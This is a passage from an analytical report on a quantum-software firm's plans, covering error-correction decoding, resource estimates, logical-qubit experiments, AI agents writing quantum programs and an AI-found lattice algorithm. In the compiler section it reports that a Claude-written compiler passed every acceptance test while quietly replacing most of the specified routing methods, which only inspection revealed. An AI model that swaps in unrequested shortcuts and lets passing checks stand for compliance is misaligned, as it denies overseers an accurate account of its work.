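2. The control electronics send the results, known together as the syndrome, to the decoder.
3. The decoder compares them with earlier rounds and infers the most likely error.
4. Software records the correction, or the machine applies it, before the next operation that depends on it.

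The decoder needs several rounds because check qubits can have errors too. If two neighbouring checks change in the same round and stay changed, the data qubit between them has probably flipped. If one check changes and then changes back a round later, the measurement was probably wrong. The decoder can also choose the wrong correction. In the three-qubit code, two flips give the same check results as a single flip of the remaining qubit, so the decoder would flip that qubit too and complete the logical error.

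Most corrections require no action on the qubits. If software detects that a qubit has flipped, it can reverse that qubit's later measurement results. The main exception is a group of gates, including the T gate, in which the machine measures a qubit partway through and the result determines the next step. The decoder has to interpret that result before the program can continue.

The error-correction cycle takes up most of a fault-tolerant machine's time, so scheduling it well is valuable. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that reading out the check qubits on IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor takes about 80% of each round, and the data qubits lose coherence while they wait. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues used the results of early checks on Quantinuum's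 Helios to decide which later checks to run. This removed about a third of the two-qubit gates and shortened the average run by about 23%, reductions that a scheduler with a fixed list of checks would miss.

### When the decoder falls behind

A superconducting processor produces a new round of check results about every microsecond, while trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines take up to a few milliseconds, according to *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a paper on fast decoding. If the decoder processes results more slowly than the machine produces them, unprocessed data piles up and the delay grows exponentially.

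Suppose a round takes 1 microsecond and the decoder needs 2 microseconds to process it. After 10 rounds, the program reaches a T gate. The decoder has finished only five rounds, so the program waits 10 microseconds for the rest. The qubits still need protection during the wait, so the machine produces 10 more rounds of data. If another T gate follows immediately, the decoder needs 20 microseconds to clear those rounds, while 20 more arrive. The wait doubles at every such gate, reaching about an hour and a half at the thirtieth and two months at the fortieth.

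Dividing the data among several processors can raise the average speed, but the slowest cases also matter because a single difficult syndrome delays every operation that depends on it.

*Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) lists decoding speeds measured on real hardware. In one superconducting experiment, a neural network on a specialised chip decoded a small surface code in 124 nanoseconds. The full path from readout to the corrective pulse took 550 nanoseconds, within a cycle of 1.25 microseconds. On Helios, an ion machine, a graphics processor decoded a different code in a median of 67 microseconds, about a thirtieth of the 2 milliseconds available.

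A single interface would have to handle both extremes. For ions, an ordinary server beside the machine may be enough. For superconducting qubits, the decoder has to sit close to the control electronics, because even light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond. PhanCode could not provide that decoder as a remote service and would again depend on hardware makers for access.

### How many physical qubits make a logical one

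The distance of a code, written d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can turn one valid logical state into another without triggering any check. A distance-2 code can detect one error but can't correct it, because it can't locate the error. A distance-3 code can correct one error, and a distance-4 code can correct one and also detect two.

Engineers usually estimate the error rate of a surface code with this formula:

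p_L ≈ A(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

- p_L is the probability of an error in the logical qubit during one cycle.
- A is a constant that depends on the code, the noise and the decoder.
- p is the probability that a physical operation, such as a gate or a measurement, goes wrong.
- p_th is the threshold. Below this physical error rate, a larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable. Above it, the additional qubits introduce more errors than the code can correct.
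- d is the distance, here an odd number.

The exponent is (d+1)/2 because a code of odd distance can correct (d−1)/2 errors, so it takes at least one more to defeat it.

Suppose A = 0.1, p = 0.1%, p_th = 1%, and a program can tolerate a logical error rate of 10^-12 per cycle. The ratio p/p_th is 0.1, so the formula becomes 0.1 × 0.1^((d+1)/2) = 10^-12. The exponent must be 11, so the distance d is 21. A surface code has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, so each logical qubit needs 441 + 440 = 881 physical qubits.

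The result depends heavily on the quality of the hardware. With A, the threshold and the target unchanged, the formula gives:

| Physical error rate | Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73 | 10,657 |
| 0.33% | 45 | 4,049 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 881 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 241 |

The top row uses the representative superconducting gate error from Zhu and Wang's survey, and the next row uses the figure for Google's Willow chip. Reducing errors from 0.5% to 0.1% cuts the number of qubits by a factor of twelve.

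The formula treats all operations as equally noisy and assumes that errors are mostly independent. Experiments on small codes now give some evidence for its basic pattern. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit on Helios using the colour code, a relative of the surface code. The error rate per cycle was 5.5 × 10^-4 at distance 3, 3.8 × 10^-5 at distance 5 and 5 × 10^-6 at distance 7. On average, each increase in distance reduced the error rate by a factor of about 12, compared with the factor of 10 assumed in the worked example.

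The distance-7 code used 73 physical qubits. If errors kept falling at the same rate, a colour code would also reach an error rate of 10^-12 at distance 21, with 661 qubits. That is a long extrapolation from a distance-7 error rate based on three failures in 29,000 runs. Rare errors that affect many qubits at once could stop the improvement long before distance 21.

### Codes with lower overhead

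In the surface code, each check involves only neighbouring qubits, which suits a flat chip. Codes with checks between distant qubits can store more logical qubits in the same number of physical ones. Berthusen and colleagues used one called C4-Helix, which holds two logical qubits in 20 data qubits at distance 6. The surface code needs 72 data qubits to hold two logical qubits at that distance, 3.6 times as many.

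Researchers at Caltech and the company Oratomic have proposed a much larger design. Ivezic (2026), in *Mitten Codes*, reports that it stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, or five per logical qubit, while even a distance-3 surface code uses nine. The 975 don't include the qubits that perform the checks. In simulations of logical operations, two failures occurred in 15 billion, but nobody has built the code.

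Error checks between distant qubits are practical on machines that can move their qubits. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with a rotating storage ring that feeds ions through a junction into two operation zones, so any two ions can meet. A superconducting chip would need either long-range wiring or a chain of SWAPs in every round, and errors from the SWAPs could cancel the benefit of these checks.

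Logical gates can also become more difficult, because the machine can't easily operate on just one logical qubit when many share the same physical qubits. C4-Helix avoids much of this problem, since many of its logical gates need only single-qubit gates and a relabelling of the ions. To support the newer codes, PhanCode would have to plan the movement of ions or atoms for every round of checks and use a different decoder for each code.

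### From an algorithm to qubits and hours

In most codes, some gates take many more resources than others. The less demanding ones are usually the Clifford gates, a family that includes the CNOT, the Hadamard and the S gate, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by i. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit built only from Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one gate outside the family. The usual choice is the T gate, which shifts the phase of |1⟩ by 45 degrees, half as much as the S gate.

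To perform a T gate, the machine first prepares an extra logical qubit in the state (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2, called a magic state. It runs a CNOT from the program's qubit to the magic state and then measures the magic state. If the result is 0, the T gate is complete. If it is 1, the program's qubit has rotated in the wrong direction and needs an S gate to correct it. The machine has to wait for the decoder before it can decide whether to apply the S gate.

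Freshly made magic states are too noisy for a long program. In a standard method called distillation, the machine uses 15 noisy states to produce a better one. If each input has error rate p, the output's is about 35p³. Inputs with an error of 0.1% therefore give an output with an error of 3.5 × 10^-8, and a second round of distillation reduces this to a negligible level but uses 225 of the original states for each final one. (A newer method, cultivation, aims to reduce the overhead by growing a good state in place and discarding failed attempts.)

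A resource estimator combines all of this. Consider a program with 100 logical qubits and 100 million T gates in sequence, on a superconducting machine with a round of 1 microsecond. Logical operations in a surface code often take about d rounds, because the machine has to repeat the checks to be sure of the result. At distance 21, the program takes 100 million × 21 microseconds, or 35 minutes. The estimator then works through the following steps:

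- **Errors:** 100 logical qubits over 2.1 billion rounds have 210 billion chances to fail. At 10^-12 each, the program finishes without a logical error about 81% of the time.
- **Distance:** At distance 23, the success rate rises to about 98%. Each logical qubit now needs 1,057 physical ones, 20% more than before, and the run takes 38 minutes.
- **Magic states:** One round of distillation would leave three or four bad states among the 100 million, so the program needs two.
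- **Factories:** Suppose the area that makes magic states (a "factory") takes up as much space as 20 logical qubits and delivers one state every 230 microseconds. The program uses one every 23 microseconds, so it needs ten factories.

The program's own data takes up 105,700 physical qubits and the factories take up another 211,400, for a total of 317,100 before the estimator adds free space for moving logical states around. Counting only the program's own logical qubits would leave out two-thirds of that total. The assumed factory is only an illustration, and a better design could be much smaller.

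The estimate also depends on the hardware. With a 2-millisecond round and 23 rounds per T gate, the same program would take 53 days. Ion and atom machines can avoid many of the repeated rounds because any two of their qubits can be brought together. With one round per gate, the program would take just over two days. A cross-platform estimator therefore needs a separate model for each type of machine, and customers should be able to see and change its assumptions.

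The number of qubits also affects the price of the machine. Jin Yirong, who founded a company that sells quantum control systems, explains that every superconducting qubit needs its own control and readout lines in *超导量子计算金贻荣* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). He estimates that these lines make up more than 60% of the total cost of a machine with about 100 qubits.

### What the leading logical qubits can do

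The experiments with the most logical qubits usually protect each one the least. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) encoded up to 94 logical qubits on the 98-qubit Helios. Their "iceberg" code uses two more physical qubits than it stores logical qubits. It can detect any single error but can't correct it, so the team discarded the affected runs. They prepared an entangled state of all 94 logical qubits with a fidelity of about 95%, and used the code to simulate a model of magnetism.

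The same team stored 48 logical qubits in a distance-4 code that can correct one error. In 5,000 runs for each of two types of starting state, they saw no logical errors, but they kept only 62% of the runs because the rest contained errors the code could detect but not correct. If 62% of runs survived each cycle, fewer than one in 100 would survive ten cycles. In a test with four logical qubits, raising the distance from 2 to 4 increased the share of runs that survived each cycle from 94.5% to 97.2%, so stronger codes should make longer programs possible.

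Infleqtion, an American maker of neutral-atom quantum computers, has run 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the company's code, too, only detects errors.

The most publicised result of 2026 is the July experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago. In its press release, IBM (2026) described a "new error correction method" that encoded 70 logical qubits and solved a problem beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The machine ran 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates on 97 physical qubits and drew random samples from the output.

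*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, describes a method that detects errors and discards the affected runs. The circuit runs on one set of qubits, and a few extra qubits check relationships that should hold across the whole calculation. The method doesn't store each logical qubit in its own group of physical qubits. It is a clever way to get a more accurate sample from a noisy machine, but it doesn't create 70 qubits that can stay reliable through an arbitrarily long program.

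The claim that the experiment was beyond classical computers lasted only a few weeks. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) noticed that the qubits formed an open line, so they could work through the circuit from one end of the line to the other instead of from start to finish in time. The amount of computation then depended on half the circuit's depth. The largest table of numbers they had to store had 2^35 entries, compared with 2^43 for the method IBM's unrestricted search had found.

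Manabe and colleagues used 256 Nvidia H100 processors to calculate the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes. IBM's machine had taken 16.1 minutes to produce the samples. The researchers also estimated that the same processors could match the quantum machine's output, including its limited accuracy, in 10.6 minutes.

IBM and Chicago responded with a different circuit and added the three critics as co-authors. The new version joins 64 qubits in a ring, which defeats the shortcut, and uses 12 more for checks. The processor produced 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.349. Manabe and colleagues consider this circuit out of reach for their method. Only about one run in 2,600 passed all the checks, and Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection can't scale indefinitely for this reason.

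Smaller experiments are closer to what a long program needs. Berthusen and colleagues ran random Clifford gates on the two logical qubits of C4-Helix without discarding any runs. The error was 2.8 × 10^-4 per gate, about a quarter of the rate without encoding. They also entangled the code with a surface code that could supply magic states, but didn't make or use a magic state. Lavasani and colleagues reached an error of 7 × 10^-5 per logical gate with distance-5 colour codes.

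Both teams decoded their results after the experiment finished. This is enough to measure error rates, but a program with T gates would need the decoded results while it was running.

| Experiment | Logical qubits | Errors the code can correct | What the team ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, iceberg code | 94 | None | An entangled state |
| IBM and Chicago | 70, later 64 | None | Random sampling |
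| Helios, distance-4 code | 48 | One | Storage and an entangled state |
| Infleqtion | 30 | None | A test of error detection |
| Helios, C4-Helix | 2 | Two | Storage and Clifford gates |
| Helios, distance-7 colour code | 1 | Three | Storage |

### The best Chinese result

PhanCode is aiming at Chinese hardware, and the strongest Chinese result appeared on 4 December 2026. *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑* (Wang Min 王敏, 2026), a report for *China Science Daily*, describes an experiment on Zuchongzhi 3.2, a 107-qubit superconducting processor at the University of Science and Technology of China. Pan Jianwei, Zhu Xiaobo and colleagues performed logical CNOT, Hadamard and S gates on distance-3 surface codes, the first complete set of logical Clifford gates on superconducting hardware. They used several rounds of checks with a neural-network decoder and didn't discard any runs.

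PhanCode's scheduling software would have to support an approach close to theirs. The team calibrated a small set of basic operations, such as merging, splitting, expanding and shrinking patches of error-correcting code, and then compiled each logical gate from them. To perform a CNOT, for example, the processor merges neighbouring patches, measures a joint property of their logical qubits and splits them again. A compiler could treat such a gate as an instruction with a known duration and area on the chip.

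The gates aren't yet accurate enough to be useful. Their average fidelity was 64.3% for the CNOT, 85.4% for the Hadamard and 84.6% for the S gate. An ordinary two-qubit gate on a superconducting chip reaches about 99.5%, so encoding currently makes the calculation far less reliable. The entangled pairs from the CNOT had fidelities of 55% to 62.4%, slightly above the 50% needed to prove entanglement. Zhu told Wang that, in simulations, halving the physical error rate would make all three gates improve as the distance increased. The set also has no T gate, and he named better magic states as a next step.

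China is closer to the leaders in storing a logical qubit than in computing with one. Google showed in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) that its distance-7 surface code had a lower logical error rate than its smaller codes, and a Chinese team achieved the same in 2025.

Jin estimated in mid-2026 that useful work on error-corrected logical qubits was about five years away. PhanCode could start developing its interface before then, because it can test the software on recorded data. The British company Riverlane has fed recorded measurements from a distance-5 code on Google's Willow through an emulator, decoded them on a specialised chip and returned the corrected results. A similar test with data from China's Zuchongzhi would show whether PhanCode's interface could keep up with that machine.

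## Using AI to write and run quantum programs

PhanCode wants AI agents to handle every step of solving a customer's problem. According to Lighthouse, the agents would model the problem, generate an algorithm, compile it, estimate the resources it needs, run it on the hardware and check the result. The evidence on how well this could work comes from other groups, which have mostly tested AI on one step at a time.

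### A request from start to finish

Suppose a broadcaster has five radio stations in a ring and only two channels, and neighbouring stations interfere if they use the same channel. Because the number of stations is odd, at least one neighbouring pair has to share a channel, so the best plan puts four of the five pairs on different channels.

The agent first turns this into mathematics by giving each station a qubit, with 0 for one channel and 1 for the other, and scoring each arrangement by the number of neighbouring pairs on different channels. Liu's library of reductions automates this kind of translation. If the broadcaster also needs two particular stations to share a channel and the agent leaves that out, every later step can work correctly and still solve the wrong problem. To catch this, separate, ordinary code should score the final answer against the original request.

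The agent might choose QAOA, the optimisation algorithm used in the S-SYNC tests. The circuit starts with every qubit in an equal mixture of 0 and 1, so all 32 arrangements are equally likely. One group of gates shifts the phase of each arrangement in proportion to its score. A second group, the mixer, rotates each qubit to turn the differences in phase into differences in probability. An ordinary computer tunes the angles of both groups.

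*A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution* (2026) lists mistakes that don't stop a program from running normally. If the agent picks a mixer that only shifts phases, as the scoring gates do, all 32 arrangements stay equally likely. If it starts the qubits in 00000 instead of an equal mixture, the scoring gates shift the phase of that one arrangement, which no measurement can detect, so the output after one round doesn't depend on the stations.

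The broadcaster might not notice that the program was broken if it looked only at the best result. Ten of the 32 arrangements are optimal, so ten random guesses include a best answer about 98% of the time. The average would reveal the error, because a correct one-round circuit can separate 3.75 pairs on average, while random guessing separates 2.5. Simulating the five qubits to check this takes only 32 amplitudes.

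The agent then compiles the circuit and estimates the resources it needs. Each neighbouring pair needs two CNOTs, so the circuit has ten, and at 99.5% fidelity per CNOT it runs without an error about 95% of the time. If the chip's qubits form a line, bringing the first and last together could take three SWAPs, which would lower the figure to 91%. An estimate made before compilation would not include this drop. The compiler could also record the wrong position for a swapped state and give two stations each other's channels. Simulating the compiled circuit would reveal this error.

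The processor's settings may have drifted between the last calibration and the job. The agent can check for this by running a brief test circuit with a known result before and after the job. The agent also needs a spending limit, because every retry costs money.

Finally, the agent compares the processor's average with the simulator's. If the simulator gives 3.75 and the processor 3.4, noise probably caused the difference. If the simulator gives 2.5, the program is probably wrong. These checks work best when people or separate software supply them, since a model that writes both a program and its test can make the same mistake in both.

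### Neural-network decoders

AI can also improve the tools that an agent would call, and decoding is one of the most developed examples. Conventional decoders for the surface code use a simplified description of the noise to match up the checks that have changed and look for the most likely errors between them. A neural network can learn from a machine's own data, including noise patterns that the description leaves out.

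Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, from 2024, is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) compares it with a strong matching decoder on Google's hardware. Each increase of two in the code's distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with matching. AlphaQubit's figure has an uncertainty of 0.09, so the size of its advantage isn't clear, but even a small advantage compounds as the distance grows. If both factors held from distance 5 to distance 21, the total reduction factor would be about 1.7 times as large with AlphaQubit as with matching.

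The original AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds per cycle, far too slow for a superconducting processor, whose cycles last one microsecond. Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) introduced a faster successor, AlphaQubit 2, in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. It combines several cycles of measurements into one step. Some of its layers carry information forward in time for each check. Others share information between checks across the code, and these save time because they can process several steps at once.

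At distance 11, the full version is 9.6 times faster than the original, and a smaller real-time version is about six times faster than the full one. The smaller version takes less than a microsecond per cycle on Google's commercial AI chips, for surface codes up to distance 11 and colour codes up to distance 9. The full version takes less than 100 microseconds per cycle even on the largest codes tested, which is fast enough for quantum computers that use ions or neutral atoms.

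In simulations with a physical noise level of 0.15%, the full version reached an error rate of 7.3 × 10^-11 per cycle on a distance-23 surface code. This was close to the rate of the best slow decoder and far lower than that of standard matching. At distance 11, the real-time version's error rate was 3.73 × 10^-6, about twice that of the full version. A logical qubit with that error rate would last about 270,000 cycles on average, or roughly a quarter of a second on a superconducting machine.

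AlphaQubit 2 processes data as fast as it arrives, but it can take up to 500 microseconds after the last measurement to deliver its answer. Stored qubits can tolerate this delay, but a program with 100 million T gates in sequence, like the one in the earlier resource estimate, might have to wait that long at every gate. The delays could total 14 hours, compared with a planned running time of 38 minutes. Senior and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet worked on reducing this delay.

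*Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) takes a different approach to the speed problem. It describes a network that splits the measurements into overlapping windows so that several processors can work at once. The network learns to give one correction bit per window, and the bits combine without a separate merging step.

The other project produced the 550-nanosecond correction loop mentioned earlier. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), the neural network ran on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, next to a superconducting processor. It protected a distance-3 code about as well as decoding after the experiment did. The team also used it to apply corrections partway through circuits with non-Clifford gates. This is closer to what a useful program needs than AlphaQubit 2's simulations of stored qubits, although the error-correcting code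 was much smaller.

PhanCode could use decoders like these behind its error-correction interface, but training them requires data from the quantum processor. For Google's Willow chip, Senior and colleagues trained AlphaQubit 2 first on general simulated noise, then on simulations fitted to Willow, and finally on measurements from the chip. A company without access to a processor could do only the first step.

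### Removing T gates

AI can also shorten a quantum program before it runs. AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Google DeepMind first presented in 2024, reduces the number of T gates in a program. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trying many actions and receiving rewards for good results.

AlphaTensor-Quantum treats the task as a game. For a circuit made only of CNOT and T gates, a three-dimensional grid of 0s and 1s, called a tensor, describes the effect of the T gates apart from Clifford corrections. The player has to write the tensor S as a sum of simple terms:

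S_ijk = Σ_r u_i^(r) u_j^(r) u_k^(r) (mod 2)

Each vector u^(r) is a list of 0s and 1s that shows which qubits contribute to one T gate. A sum with 50 terms therefore gives a circuit with 50 T gates. In each move, the player chooses a vector and subtracts its term from the tensor. The game ends when only zeros are left, and the player gets a higher reward for shorter games.

The system matched or beat earlier methods on many standard circuits. For multiplication in finite fields, which cryptographers use, it found a method similar to Karatsuba's, a shortcut for multiplying large numbers. Anyone can check such a result exactly by adding up the terms and comparing the sum with the original tensor.

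If an optimiser halved the T gates in the 100-million-gate program, the running time would fall from 38 minutes to 19, as long as the remaining gates still ran one after another. But the basic game doesn't count CNOTs or the movement of qubits. It also can't represent Hadamard gates, and removing them from the circuit can take extra qubits. A compiler still has to check whether the new circuit is faster on a particular machine.

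### A compiler written by Claude

Researchers have tried several ways of using AI to route ions between traps. One group used reinforcement learning to train a program to move ions around a simulated chip. Another tried to have a language model write the movements directly, but got complete schedules only for circuits with few qubits.

In *Efficient LLM-Generated Shuttling Compilers for Complex Trapped-Ion Architectures*, Kreppel, Salkhordeh and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to help write a compiler for trapped-ion quantum computers. They ran the model without extra training through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It wrote the two functions that choose the ions' starting positions and plan their movements. The researchers supplied the rest, including a validator that checked every schedule and that the model wasn't allowed to change. The finished compiler is ordinary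 Python code and runs without the model.

The first compiler was for traps arranged in a straight line with one place to perform gates. It passed all eight of the team's acceptance tests on the first attempt. In one test, every gate used the same two ions, so a good compiler wouldn't need to move any ions. The team then asked the model to improve its own code. Among other changes, the model made the compiler try each starting arrangement and its mirror image and keep the shorter schedule.

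Kreppel and colleagues compared Claude's compiler with a heavily optimised one that people had written for the same layout. On 153 circuits of 3 to 16 qubits, the human-written compiler typically needed 1.19 times as many time steps, and it did better on only ten. The gap was largest for the quantum Fourier transform, where Claude's compiler needed up to 72% fewer steps. However, Claude's compiler was slower to run on some large circuits. It took about 1,950 seconds on one with 49 qubits, while the human-written compiler took 270.

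People contributed more to this result than is apparent from the headline numbers. The prompt included a complete algorithm based on earlier human-written compilers, because Opus 4.7 hadn't managed to produce a working compiler without one. It also included an instruction to choose the next gate from all those that were ready, while the older compiler followed a fixed order. Claude implemented the algorithm well and made good improvements, but the team thinks this instruction is the most likely source of the advantage.

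The second compiler, for traps with junctions, passed all 14 acceptance tests at the first attempt, even though it had replaced most of the specified routing methods with a simpler strategy. The validator could confirm that the schedules were legal, but not that the code followed the instructions. The team found the substitution by examining the compiler. After further work, this compiler needed up to 43% fewer steps than its human-written counterpart.

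The team also had Claude write a general compiler for many trap layouts. For all seven families of larger circuits, it needed more steps in total on a straight-line layout than the human-written compiler. For the Fourier transform, the general compiler needed 299,000 steps, the human-written one 267,000 and Claude's specialised one 79,000. This fits the earlier evidence that a single compiler for every machine performs worse than a separate compiler for each machine.

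AI could make it practical to maintain a compiler for each machine. Kreppel and colleagues say that developing one by hand takes several months, while writing the specification and generating the code took a few days. PhanCode could use S-SYNC and other human-designed compilers as starting points. The evidence so far is about movement schedules for machines with one gate zone. Real machines often have several, and the harder job of coordinating gates in different zones remains to be done.

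### Testing agents on whole tasks

Other researchers have tested whether language models can write quantum programs from a description. *When AI meets quantum information* describes QAgent, a group of agents that writes programs in OpenQASM, a common language for quantum circuits. It also describes Qiskit HumanEval, a test with more than 100 tasks for Qiskit, IBM's quantum programming toolkit. A small IBM model trained on quantum code did much better than general-purpose models on such tasks.

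In a 2025 test called QuanBench, the best models solved fewer than 40% of 44 Qiskit tasks on their first attempt, according to *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026). Those models are older than Claude Fable 5, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

QuanBench's grading method is still useful because it compares what two programs do to every possible input. A test that tried only 0 and 1 couldn't tell a Hadamard gate from a 90-degree rotation, since both gates would give 0 half the time and 1 half the time. But starting from the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the Hadamard always gives 0 and the rotation always gives 1.

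QuanBench instead measures process fidelity. For two n-qubit programs with matrices U and V, this is |Tr(U†V)|²/4^n, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and U† is the inverse of U. It is 1 if the programs are equivalent and 0 for the Hadamard and the rotation. Each matrix has 4^n entries, so the full calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of qubits grows.

Newer benchmarks such as *QuanBench+* (2026) test more of the work of quantum programming. *QuanBench+* sets the same 42 tasks in three toolkits, Qiskit, PennyLane and Cirq. Comparing a model's results across them can show whether it understands the quantum problem or has mainly learned one toolkit's commands. PhanCode's agents would face a similar challenge when they switched between processors.

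*ORBIT-Q* (2026) goes further and gives agents research tasks such as tuning variational circuits, where the circuit, the optimisation and the classical calculations have to work together. The benchmark compares running times as well as correctness. It also rates the toolkits, because even a capable agent can fail if a toolkit lacks the functions it needs. PhanCode could therefore improve its agents' results by writing better tools for them, without training a better model.

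*A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent* describes an experiment to test one such aid. Two agents receive the same task, basic instructions and number of repair attempts. One also gets a short file of rules about quantum programming, but no finished circuits, tuned angles or answers. The experiment grades separately whether the program finishes, whether it makes sense as a quantum program and how well it solves the task. The broken radio-station programs would pass the first test but fail the second.

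Agents would also need to work with real hardware. Laboratories calibrate a qubit by varying a setting, such as the length of a pulse, and plotting the response. QCalEval, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether AI models can interpret these plots. To calibrate a qubit, an agent must also choose the next experiment and recognise when a strange result comes from faulty equipment.

### A new quantum algorithm

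The most impressive example of AI designing a quantum algorithm is a new attack on certain lattice problems, found by an internal research version of Claude. Anthropic published it on 30 November 2026 in one of four papers on the model's results about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

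In a typical lattice system, the secret is a list of numbers. The public key contains equations about those numbers, each with a small random error. The errors prevent an attacker from finding the secret with school algebra, so the attacker has to find a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys small, many systems generate most of the equations by shifting the numbers in a few of them. This gives the lattice extra structure, which Claude's algorithm exploits.

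*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), ignoring smaller factors. Here n is the size of each structured block and k describes the number of blocks. For a fixed k, the time grows roughly as n to the power of a constant times log n. This is quasi-polynomial growth, which is far slower than exponential growth.

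With the constant set to 1 and logarithms in base 2, a block size of 256 would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations. A block size of 65,536 would take 2^256, while an algorithm that took 2^n operations would need 2^65,536. But with a constant of 16, even a block size of 256 would take 2^1,024. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Those standards also add security by using more blocks and keep the block size at 256, so they avoid the kind of growth that the algorithm handles best.

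The attack is therefore no threat to systems in use today, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Its importance is theoretical. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, written before the paper came out, expected the method to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms in general. He also pointed out that researchers often improve such constants. (Weaknesses in other encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since disclosed are unrelated to these papers.)

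Nobody could have tested this algorithm by running it. Anthropic instead published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* reports that Anthropic gave that second check to AI models (Martin, 2026).

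The result is relevant to PhanCode because it shows that AI can invent quantum algorithms, not only assemble known ones. Turning an algorithm into something a customer can use is a different task. CIRG's panel had AI models help optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need, which is close to the resource estimation in PhanCode's plan. The estimate showed that the algorithm would need far too many resources to be practical.

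### Checking larger programs

Most commercial programs won't come with a Lean proof, and many will be too large to simulate in full. An agent can still test the same code on smaller problems whose correct output is available. It can also replace the T gates in a large circuit with Clifford gates and simulate the result on an ordinary computer, even with hundreds of qubits. The simulation would reveal a lost qubit or a misplaced CNOT, but not a wrong T gate.

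Another test is to run a program and then run it in reverse, which should return every qubit to 0. This is a good measure of noise, but it can't reveal a mistake in the algorithm, because a wrong program followed by its reverse should also return every qubit to 0.

Sometimes checking the answer is enough. If a quantum computer finds the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the result. A delivery route is easy to measure, but its length doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. Many methods for finding a molecule's lowest energy prepare a trial state and measure its energy, which can't be below the true minimum. Apart from measurement error, a lower result is therefore closer to the minimum, but the customer doesn't know how close.

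Random sampling is even harder to check, because no single output is right or wrong. Manabe and colleagues needed 256 powerful processors to calculate the probabilities of IBM's samples. That calculation would be impossible for a larger circuit, and customers would have to rely on tests of the machine's individual parts.

An agent can also return a correct answer without any help from the quantum processor. If it is free to write any code, it can solve the radio-station problem by trying all 32 arrangements on an ordinary computer. The channels would be right, but the broadcaster would have paid for a quantum processor that contributed nothing. PhanCode would need to record which calculations ran where and compare the cost with that of a purely classical solution.

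### General models or a specialist firm

A customer with access to a strong general-purpose model might not need PhanCode to write its quantum programs. Opus 4.7 had no special training in compilers for ion traps, and the more recent Claude Fable 5, given the same instructions, beat the human-written compilers on the largest circuits more often than Opus 4.7 did. IBM's specialised model outperformed general ones, but that comparison is from 2024. If a small company trained its own model for quantum code, the next general model could overtake it.

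Specialists still contributed a great deal to the successful examples, including the ion-trap compilers. Schmid and colleagues consider poor understanding of the hardware a common obstacle for compiler developers. A firm that collected accurate hardware descriptions, reliable tests and examples of past failures would have information a general model lacks, and it could switch to a better model whenever one came out.

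PhanCode's scientists have the background to build such a collection, but the most valuable data belongs to the companies that make the processors, and those companies can use general models too. Ferdinand Schmidt-Kaler, a physicist who worked on the Claude-written compilers, is affiliated with the ion-trap maker neQxt. A hardware maker with expertise like his could produce its own compiler in days and keep its calibration data private.

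PhanCode would have more to offer customers who use processors from several makers, since each maker has little reason to build good tools for its competitors' machines. It could also help hardware makers compare designs before they build them. Without building either trap, Kreppel and colleagues found in tests that a densely connected one needed up to ten times fewer movement steps than a corridor-like one. Rivals such as the agent platform UnitaryLab can use the same general models, so PhanCode's advantage would have to come from its tests and its access to hardware.

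## Using quantum computers to improve AI

PhanCode also plans to use quantum processors to improve AI models. The July announcement lists "AI model optimisation" among the uses of the company's software and earmarks money for research on "quantum artificial intelligence", but it defines neither phrase. Optimising a model could mean training it faster, making it more accurate, shrinking it or lowering the cost of each answer. The model could be a chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters or a classifier with four inputs. PhanCode hasn't said which kind of processor it would use or which classical method it expects to beat.

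The team's past work suggests that it will use variational circuits, which are quantum circuits with adjustable parameters. A classical computer tunes these parameters, much as it would train a neural network.

### Training a variational circuit

One qubit is enough to show how training works. Suppose the circuit has to learn to label an input as +1 or −1:

1. Load the data. The qubit starts in |0⟩, and a gate rotates it by an angle that stands for the input, here 30 degrees.
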